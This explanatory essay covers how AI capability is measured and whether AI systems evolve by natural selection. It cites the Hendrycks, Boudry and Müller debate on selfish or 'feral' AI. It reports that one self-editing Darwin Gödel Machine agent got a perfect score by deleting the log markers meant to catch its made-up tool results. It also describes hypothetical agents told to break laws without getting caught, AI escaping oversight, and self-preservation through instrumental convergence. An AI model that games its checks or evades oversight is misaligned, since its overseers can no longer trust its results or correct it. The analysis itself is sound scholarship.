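Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, saying that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is very bad at working out what the user wanted. Both complaints are personal impressions, though they fit Epoch's results.

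A task's size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced one that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But the model got constant feedback from whether the code ran, and it would get no error message if it wrote a joyless poetry course.

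The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, judging whether a customer would accept the finished work. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models could do. They do show how much one model's scores can differ between tests, since GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities.

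### How long a task a model can finish

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, mostly in software and research engineering. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

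where t is the time a human expert needs, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the length at which it succeeds half the time. A horizon of ten hours therefore doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours, or that anyone could leave it alone for that long.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, and to about 14 and a half hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026. METR (2026) wrote in January that even its updated test had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, so the figure for Opus 4.6 is imprecise. Current models can probably do considerably more.

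Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about an hour and three minutes, much shorter than its 50% horizon. If the curve through those two points held for very short tasks, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about three minutes and 99% on tasks of about nine seconds. Those estimates are probably too pessimistic, because METR doesn't design the curve for tasks that easy, but they show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work that has to be right nearly every time.

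People also fail more often on longer tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers judging a model's time horizon against people's own success rate instead of a fixed 50%. If the success rates of the model and people fall about equally fast as tasks get longer, the curves may not cross until the tasks are absurdly long. The title's figure is about 844,000 years. That figure isn't a measurement to rely on, but the same model's horizon can be hours or hundreds of thousands of years depending on the human baseline.

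### What programmers produce with AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

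The studies are compatible because a pull request comes earlier in the process than a release, which also needs someone to decide what to build, review the changes and test the result. If writing code had taken 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest stayed the same, releases would rise by about 30%. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that organizations limit AI's effects.

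The doubling is also less impressive than it sounds. Developers told to double their output may split one change into two, and a constant reversal rate means twice as many reversed changes. Downloads, the measure that best reflects demand for the software, improved least.

Neither study shows whether AI programs better than people do. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026), the well-known programmer George Hotz is more specific, naming three models that each outperform him at a different task. GPT-6.2 Astra often writes a small block of code better than he would, a Gemini model is better at writing code for graphics chips, and Fable 5.2 directed other models in building a server that performs better than anything he could build in a similar time. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields. GPT-6.2 Astra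 came first overall but did badly at software engineering, which suggests that software engineering takes different skills from writing excellent short pieces of code.

### Robots and laundry

Some of the clearest remaining gaps are in physical work. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. They had five practice runs at each of ten tasks before the rooms and lighting changed. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5.

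All nine models got full marks for steering the robot around a warehouse, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. Grasping was the main problem. Whenever a robot lifted a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate test with a dish the models knew was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

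Some of the weakness comes from the software between the model and the robot. In an experiment by a group called Robocurve, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts and took four minutes, still far longer than the few seconds most adults would need.

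Progress can also be fast. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's description of real robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap under Fable's control.

Specialized systems already do useful work in narrow settings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, or about 40 mistakes per 1,000 parts. Whether this is good enough depends on how serious the mistakes are and how often people make them at the same station.

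### Whether "smarter" names one thing

Epoch does put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It needs a statistical method to do this because no model has taken every benchmark, and a score of 60% on a hard one may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. The method resembles the one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

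where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the available results at once.

If α is 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 150, 88% on one of difficulty 140 and 12% on one of difficulty 160. If a second model has taken only the two harder benchmarks and scored 88% and 50%, its capability must be 160. The shared benchmarks make the two models comparable. The units are arbitrary, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. Epoch set the scale when it launched the index in 2025, by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

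*The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gives Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on Epoch's index, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra's score probably changed because Epoch re-estimates the scale as new results arrive. When Lee split the index by subject, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall ranking would therefore mislead anyone choosing a model to write software.

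A single scale of ability is useful only if abilities tend to rise together, and in language models they mostly do. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one common factor accounted for about 80% of the differences between models on standard benchmarks, compared with the usual 40% to 50% for people on mental tests. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors across 29 models and 27 tasks, which were reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Both studies used models that are now old.

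A strong common factor can simply reflect that newer and larger models are better at almost everything, as older children are. An invented example with four models shows how this can hide a trade-off:

| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 20 | 30 |
| Older model B | 30 | 20 |
| Newer model A | 80 | 90 |
| Newer model B | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and writing is 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, but within each generation the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing. A single scale would correctly place the newer models far above the older ones, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the two newer ones.

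Models of the same generation also differ in ways the index barely reflects. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored within about two points of each other on RoboDojo, but on Artificial Analysis's humanoid robot they scored 46.1 and 29.1, so even controlling a robot may not be a single ability. GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly tied for first place on the index despite guessing on 59% of the questions it can't answer. Strong Go programs have blind spots, and a model that leads the index could have one too.

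The scale has a more basic problem when it includes people as well as models. Its formula gives each task one difficulty for everyone, so whoever has the higher capability should do at least as well on every task. That is a reasonable approximation for models, which learn from similar data by similar methods. But most people find loading a washing machine far easier than solving an olympiad problem, while the reverse is true for current models. Giving a person and a model one capability score each can't reproduce both results, so Kevin Kelly's objection to "smarter than humans" is much stronger than the same objection to calling one model smarter than another.

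## Whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

A model that can't load a washing machine could still evolve, because natural selection doesn't require any particular ability. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from each other.
2. Differences in reproduction: some kinds of member survive and reproduce more than others.
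3. Heredity: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

Lewontin points out that the conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to anything that varies, reproduces and inherits, from molecules to whole species. They don't require scarcity either. Suppose one strain of bacteria divides every 20 minutes and another every 30, with plenty of food for both. Starting from one cell each, the faster strain has 32,768 cells after five hours and the slower strain has 1,024. The faster strain makes up 97% of the population, although neither took anything from the other. Whether AI competes with people for resources is therefore a separate question from whether it evolves.

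AI models clearly vary. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Many were made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose. A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's adjustable numbers, so fine-tuning provides heredity. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats models as a family tree in which every fine-tuned model has exactly one parent.

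Models also differ greatly in how many descendants they have. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. Eighteen came directly from the original, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

Lewontin's heredity condition requires that the descendants of a much-copied model also get copied more than others. The family trees don't show whether this happens, but it seems likely, because a developer who starts from a capable model usually ends up with a capable one. Openly published models therefore probably meet all three conditions. That would make each of them an evolutionary agent, meaning a member of a population that changes by natural selection. But the conditions are easy to meet, and dog breeds also meet them.

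### What the family trees show

Laufer and colleagues compared related models by their accompanying descriptions, which list traits such as license, languages and intended task. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But siblings were usually more alike than parent and child, which is unexpected if mutations are random. If each copy changed a random 10% of its parent's traits, a model would share 90% of its traits with its parent and only about 81% with a sibling. If every developer instead changed the same 10% in the same way, siblings would be identical but still share only 90% with their parent.

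Changes between parent models and their fine-tuned versions tended to go in the same direction. About 15% of fine-tuned models had a different license from their parent, mostly a more permissive one, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. Models that listed many languages were fine-tuned into models that listed only English. On average, a parent's documentation was about twice as long as its child's.

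Software often fills in models' description pages automatically, though, and about 30% of derived models had a page with a note about this. Two siblings' pages could therefore look alike because their developers used the same publishing tool, even if the models behaved quite differently. The study is good evidence that models have lines of descent and that people change them in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence about how the models' abilities evolve.

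### What the unit of selection is

Biologists call something a "unit of selection" if it varies, passes on its differences and leaves more or fewer copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators (usually genes), which make copies of themselves, from interactors (usually organisms), which interact with their environment as single wholes and so affect how many copies there are. In AI, the file that holds a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) is a natural candidate for the replicator, and the running model is a natural candidate for the interactor.

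*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages, rather than weights alone, as the units of selection. A company that runs a model on 100,000 chips may have made 100,000 identical copies, but selection can't change a population whose members are all the same. People also usually choose a whole model, because it writes good code or costs little to run, rather than individual weights. On this view, a new model can also inherit from an older one through its training data, design or training recipe, even if the company starts again with fresh weights.

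Other units of selection are possible. Prompts, the written instructions people give to models, could evolve even if the models stay the same, because people copy, edit and share them. Agents could evolve too, since one agent can be copied more than another with the same model if it has better code around the model. Companies vary and imitate each other, but a successful company usually grows instead of reproducing, so companies fit Lewontin's conditions less well.

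Selection can work on several of these units at once, and in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mold *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle outreproduces the normal kind inside the cell, but a mold with only the abnormal kind dies. Something similar could happen if a prompt made people's agents less useful but they shared it because it was funny.

### Why training is more like growing up

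Ordinary training improves one model through millions of small changes. It is not natural selection, because no rival models leave different numbers of descendants. Dalla Riva compares training to the development of a single organism and says natural selection happens among finished models, when people copy some and abandon others.

Development and selection can be hard to separate. Lewontin notes that selection among cells happens inside a growing body. In the immune system, for example, cells whose antibodies match an invader multiply faster than the rest. Reinforcement learning faintly resembles this, because it favors a model's successful attempts. However, those attempts have no descendants, and the result is still one changed model. A company that trains ten versions and continues only from the best one is doing something closer to selection.

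### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price found a way to separate the effect of selection from other causes of change, which he published in *Selection and Covariance* (1970). The Price equation gives the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is a member's trait and w is its number of descendants. A bar over a letter means the average, and Δz is how much a member's descendants differ from it in that trait. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. It measures selection and is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants. The remaining part, called transmission, measures how much descendants differ from their parents, where E is an average over the parents.

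Suppose that a population contains three models, and the trait is the average length of their answers in words. Developers derive new models from each and make some of them briefer:

| Lineage | Answer length (z) | Descendants (w) | Change in each descendant (Δz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 4 | −20 |
| C | 300 | 7 | −40 |

The average of w × z is (100 + 800 + 2,100)/3, or 1,000. The average length is 200 words and the average number of descendants is 4, so the covariance is 1,000 − 800, or 200. Dividing by 4 shows that selection adds 50 words to the average answer. The average of w × Δz is (0 − 80 − 280)/3, or −120, and dividing by 4 shows that transmission removes 30 words. The average answer therefore gets 20 words longer. Averaging the twelve descendants directly gives the same result, since one answers in 100 words, four in 180 and seven in 260, for an average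 of 220.

If the developers had shortened every descendant by 50 words, selection and transmission would have canceled out. Wordier models would still leave more descendants, and those descendants would still be wordier than the others, but the average would stay at 200 words. This case counts against Lewontin's claim that the three conditions are necessary and sufficient, which he made in a 1985 version quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) examines the standard summaries and offers two new ones.

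Developers can also override selection completely. If they set every descendant's answer length to 150 words, selection still contributes +50, but transmission contributes −100, and the average falls to 150. This leaves no variation in length, so selection can't affect it in the next generation. AI developers often have this much control over a new model, which people rarely have over the offspring of wild animals.

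The equation is true of any population, because it only rearranges the arithmetic. It doesn't explain why lineage C had seven descendants. The number would be the same whether customers liked long answers or the model had copied itself onto other people's computers.

### How Darwinian AI evolution is

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Each population has a position along several dimensions, with textbook cases at one end and marginal ones at the other. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, apply this idea to AI. The table uses six dimensions from their discussion:

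| Dimension | Textbook case | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | Very high, with occasional errors | Exact for a copied file, much lower for a retrained model |
| Effect of small changes | Usually small | Often small for fine-tuning, but random changes to code usually break it |
| Reason for success | The member's own features | Partly ability, but also price, license and the maker's reputation |
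| Specialized reproduction | Only some cells, such as eggs and sperm, start the next generation | Similar, since running copies leave no descendants and developers work from a stored file |
| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | Weights often come from one parent, but data, code and ideas pass between unrelated models |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation | Mostly deliberate changes by developers |

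Evolution needs accurate copying, but perfect copying would stop it because no new variation would appear. After repairs, cells make at most about one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, which has been enough for evolution to continue. Most computer viruses reproduce without mutating, so Boudry and Friederich count them as a marginal case.

Borrowing between lineages also weakens the comparison with biological evolution. When a laboratory publishes a better training method, its rivals can adopt it within months, and models with no common ancestor acquire the same feature. Bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, so borrowing doesn't rule out natural selection. But borrowing does make a family tree based on models' weights a poor record of where their abilities came from.

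Boudry and Friederich consider intelligent direction the most important difference between AI development and natural selection. An engineer can foresee that a change will help and can replace a whole design at once, whereas natural selection has to proceed mostly by small steps that each work. On the question of whether AI would become selfish, they give even more weight to who does the selecting. AI models as people now develop them look like a marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

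### Blind evolution inside a computer

Software can also evolve in a much more Darwinian way. The ecologist Thomas Ray showed this with Tierra, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself, and released it into the memory of a simulated computer. The system introduced random errors into the programs and, when the memory filled up, deleted some of them, generally starting with the oldest. Ray gave the programs no task and no score, so a program succeeded only by leaving copies.

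Shorter programs soon appeared and had an advantage because they took less time to copy. Some were only 45 instructions long and had lost the instructions for copying. They were parasites that reproduced by running a neighboring program's copying instructions, though nobody had written parasitism into the system. Programs that resisted the parasites then evolved, followed by others that exploited the parasites by diverting their computing time.

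Tierra shows that natural selection in a computer can produce strategies its designer never specified. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary software. Ray designed Tierra's programming language so that programs would often survive random changes, while programs in most languages are far more likely to break. Tierra's programs were also tiny, and they evolved to copy themselves efficiently without becoming generally intelligent.

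### Directed change and inherited learning

Tierra's mutations were blind: they occurred whether or not they would help. Before Darwin, Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives, so a blacksmith's children would inherit strong arms. Animals mostly don't inherit this way, but AI models routinely do, because models built from a fine-tuned model start with whatever it has learned.

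Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speed of blind selection, inherited learning and directed search in a mathematical model. Each member of a population inherits a probability, f, of choosing the first of two actions. The environment then makes one action succeed, and only members that chose it have offspring. The population grows fastest when f equals p, the probability that the first action succeeds. If everyone always chose the same action, the population would die out the first time it failed. The growth lost to a poor choice of f is

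R = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In the main example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one member in 10,000 already has the new best behavior. The loss for the others is about 0.081, so this minority typically grows about 8% faster than they do each generation. At that rate, it needs about 114 generations to become half of the population.

With selection alone, the population takes an average of 145 generations to cut its loss to 1% of the starting level. If members also learn, and each generation passes on a 10% reduction in the gap between its behavior and the best behavior, it takes 22. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its starting size, which takes 22 generations because 0.9²² is just under 0.1.

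In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, the members also try out a change before learning, which closes up to half of the remaining gap. The average falls to 6.2 generations, or to 3.9 if they try ten changes and keep the best.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so selection can only spread behavior that some members already have. If one member in 100 had started with the right behavior, that minority would have grown to half the population in only about 57 generations. Lo and Zhao also assume that the learners' attempts always go in the right direction, which favors learning. But the general result is plausible, since a population that can improve its members doesn't have to wait for the descendants of a lucky few to replace everyone else.

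Speed is a disadvantage if the test rewards the wrong value. Suppose it rewards f = 0.55 when the best value is still 0.6. The members quickly settle on 0.55, and searching harder only gets them there sooner. Natural selection still favors the minority at 0.6, but its advantage is now only about 0.5% a generation, so it would need about 1,800 generations to become half the population.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

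A working example of directed change is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code. Its name comes partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests:

1. The system starts with one coding agent.
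2. In each round it picks a parent from its archive of agents. High scorers are more likely to be picked, as are agents with few offspring, and no agent's chance falls to zero.
3. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code.
4. The new agent takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the system's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. In a separate run on Polyglot, another programming benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions without the archive did worse, as did versions in which the original agent made all the changes. The archive may help because an agent with a mediocre score can have high-scoring descendants.

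The agents vary, inherit code and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But people chose the tests and wrote the rule for picking parents, and the agents couldn't change that rule. The language model also stayed the same throughout, so only the code around it evolved.

Selection in the system also favored a way to pass a test without solving the problem, which is the failure that Lo and Zhao describe. The test used markers in the agent's log to detect when the agent had made up the results of tools it never ran. Lo and Zhao report that a descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

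Later systems change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole branches of the family tree. Branch performance is closer than a single agent's score to Lewontin's idea of a contribution to future generations. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, which moves another part of the process from the designers to the system.

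### Selection among finished models

Dalla Riva asks what selection between models could add to ordinary training. A language model is trained to predict text, so training does little to improve its ability to detect differences that barely affect the next word. Users may care a lot about such a difference, for example whether a long proof is valid. If people keep and copy the models that detect it better, selection can favor an ability that training alone hardly rewards.

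Dalla Riva tested this with very small models trained on computer code. Each model inherited a setting that determined how much of its training code kept the brackets. Nobody labeled the code as valid or invalid during training. Selection favored models that predicted valid code, where every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, better than code with scrambled brackets. Over 25 generations, the average setting rose from 0.47 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

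The experiment shows that selection between models can change what their descendants learn, though here too a person decided what counted as success. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that commercial AI works this way and considers the theory's assumptions more plausible in the laboratory. The theory requires a model's success to depend only on its own performance, but in a real market it also depends on which other models are available. New products and changing demand can also change what counts as success before selection has much effect.

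### Language models that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce and evolve without an outside program selecting the best ones. The main experiments used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million adjustable numbers. Each model produced a text that was both the instructions for building its offspring and the material its offspring learned. Mistakes in the text acted as mutations. All the experiments ran in a restricted environment without internet access.

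Most mutations were fatal because they broke the instructions, but some were harmless, and both offspring and grandoffspring inherited them, so there was heritable variation. Hintze then started a population of 100 models from an ancestor that copied itself badly. Each model had the same amount of computing, and those that used less of it to reproduce and copied themselves accurately left more working offspring. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies among the offspring had risen from 5.5% to 92%. The improvement came from two mutations, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both.

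An earlier attempt shows how much the rule for reproduction matters. There, models that used fewer resources to reproduce were more likely to become parents, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

In a simple game, another lineage had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The first model got about half of the trials right, as a random player would. After 107 rounds of selection, the lineage played perfectly. The experimenter's score determined which offspring continued, so the result is evidence of adaptation but not of evolution without a human goal.

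Whatever did not affect selection tended to decay. One lineage carried 100 facts that made no difference to its success, and after 300 rounds it could answer only 84 of the questions about them.

These results go further than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because the language models themselves reproduced. The process still depended partly on people. An existing AI model wrote the first self-copying text at Hintze's request, and the environment supplied the computing and ran every step. Hintze compares this to a virus, which needs a host cell to reproduce but still evolves.

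Copying a model's file exactly is easy but produces no variation. Hintze randomly changed the weights of tiny models while copying them. Many populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated, and the survivors improved only slightly at a block game before levelling off. In twelve populations, a mutation switched off further mutation, so the models made perfect copies of themselves and stopped evolving. Biological organisms can't stop evolving this way because they can't copy themselves perfectly.

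Hintze also tested a real language model with about 600 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, by training a new model on text the first had generated. The new model learned to reproduce the instructions almost exactly, but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A large company has far more computing power, so computing time alone wouldn't stop it, but copies made this way might still fall short of their parents.

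Hintze suggests that a large model might avoid both problems by copying its weights and fine-tuning the copy on material that it also passes on and changes. Hintze didn't test this method and considers it closer to Lamarck's kind of inheritance than to Darwin's.

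## Whether AI is becoming a rival or is bred by people

Dairy cows and wolves meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection equally well, but only wolves have been rivals to people, because farmers decide which cows breed. Much of the debate about AI's evolutionary future is about whether AI systems will be more like cows or wolves. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, describes a breeder scenario, in which people choose what counts as success and control the copying, and an ecosystem scenario, in which copying and selection happen without human control. The paper's critics call systems in the ecosystem scenario "feral", the word for domestic animals that have escaped and breed on their own.

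### The argument that selection favors selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, set off the current debate. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to control it.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.
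3. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whatever the system's motives. A lion that kills cubs fathered by other males knows nothing about genetics, but it leaves more descendants than a lion that cares for every cub, so the behavior spreads. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. The definition is broad enough to include the power loom, so the alarming part of the conclusion, that AI systems will deceive people and seek power, needs a separate argument.

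Hendrycks imagines companies competing through AI agents. At first they tell their agents never to break the law. Then a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. This agent usually behaves like the others, but it does better whenever a crime would be profitable. Rivals give their agents the same instruction or lose business. Meanwhile, people who have checked an agent's work for months without finding a mistake stop checking, because checking costs money. Agents get bank accounts and control over other agents. Eventually AI systems design the next AI systems, perhaps several generations within minutes, and the original designers' intentions hardly matter.

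Cooperation evolves in nature, mostly among relatives or between animals that can return favors. Hendrycks doubts such cooperation would protect people from AI, because AI systems aren't our relatives and would gain little from our favors once they can do everything better than we can. He also thinks a few well-behaved systems wouldn't help much, because the selfish ones would outcompete them.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that these arguments are all verbal. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and he wanted to see one before accepting such an extreme conclusion. He said the model should assume that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least for a while, and that most people don't want a ruthless assistant. It should also assume that people can use contracts to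 give an AI a reason to work for them, as employers do with employees.

For example, suppose a project brings in 100 if an agent works hard and 40 if it doesn't, and hard work costs the agent the equivalent of 20. If the agent pays the owner a fixed 70 and keeps the rest, it gains 10 by working hard and loses 30 by slacking, so the owner doesn't need to watch it. But this works only if the agent cares about gains and losses and somebody can make it pay, and Hendrycks fears that people will lose that kind of power.

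The disagreement depends on whether selfish AI systems get copied more than honest ones, and on how many of them developers catch. As a crude model, suppose that selfish systems would get 10% more copies than honest ones in each generation without interference, but that developers catch and withdraw some of them. If developers catch 5%, the selfish systems still grow about 4.5% faster than the honest ones, and go from 1% of the population to half in about 104 generations. The break-even point is about 9%, so if developers catch 15%, the selfish share shrinks. Cowen's assumption about pleasing people means that selfishness might bring fewer copies even before developers intervene. Hendrycks has to show that it brings more, and that developers will catch too few selfish systems to cancel that advantage. He gives reasons for both claims but doesn't estimate the size of the advantage or the share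 that developers will catch.

### The case that AI is domesticated

Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's conditions to show that AI will evolve, and those conditions also cover deliberate breeding. But his evidence that evolution produces selfishness comes from animals such as lions and parasites, which evolved without anyone choosing among them. Breeding can have the opposite effect. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least don't breed from them. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions don't depend on this distinction, but they argue that any prediction about how AI will behave does depend on it.

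Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. House cats only partly meet this test, since most choose their own mates. AI models easily meet it, because companies decide which ones to develop, copy and release. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. AI systems now do much more of the research behind their successors than they did then, but companies still choose which models to train and sell.

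Boudry and Friederich expect that if the AI systems took over that choice as well, they would plan their own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. This may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because a population of AI systems that bred itself with foresight could become a rival to people without any blind selection.

Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, because its traits depend on what its breeders want. Breeders made the American Bully XL, a dog that can seriously injure people, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

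Hendrycks's remaining point is that competition might produce dangerous systems that no single breeder wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety too.

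They admit that AI differs from both. It has far more uses, and so more ways to go wrong, and engineers understand its inner workings much less well. It may matter more that an airline's customers are on the plane, whereas someone who buys an agent to trade shares or write advertisements may never meet the people it harms. Customers won't push hard for safety in such cases, so laws would have to require it.

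### Why breeding for intelligence may be different

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry co-wrote a standard work on the major transitions in evolution, such as the appearance of many-celled organisms. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They think it may emerge soon and could bring about another major transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly 4 billion years.

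Müller and colleagues don't think that breeding guarantees control. Farmers selected cattle for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait affects whether the farmer stays in charge. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system get around its controls. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeding made farm animals easier to control over thousands of years, while breeding for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and more likely to do so. In the crude model above, smarter systems would be harder to catch. If the share that developers catch fell from 15% to 5%, selfish systems would go from shrinking to spreading, even though selfishness gave them no more of an advantage than before.

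In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies with the example of chess engines. Programmers have selected these engines for strength for decades. The engines now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. Boudry thinks a desire to survive or dominate arises only if someone programs it or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it, and that intelligence alone doesn't bring it.

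Many people who fear AI would dispute this without appealing to evolution. They argue that almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system a reason to protect itself, which is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums this up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry finds the argument weak and speculative.

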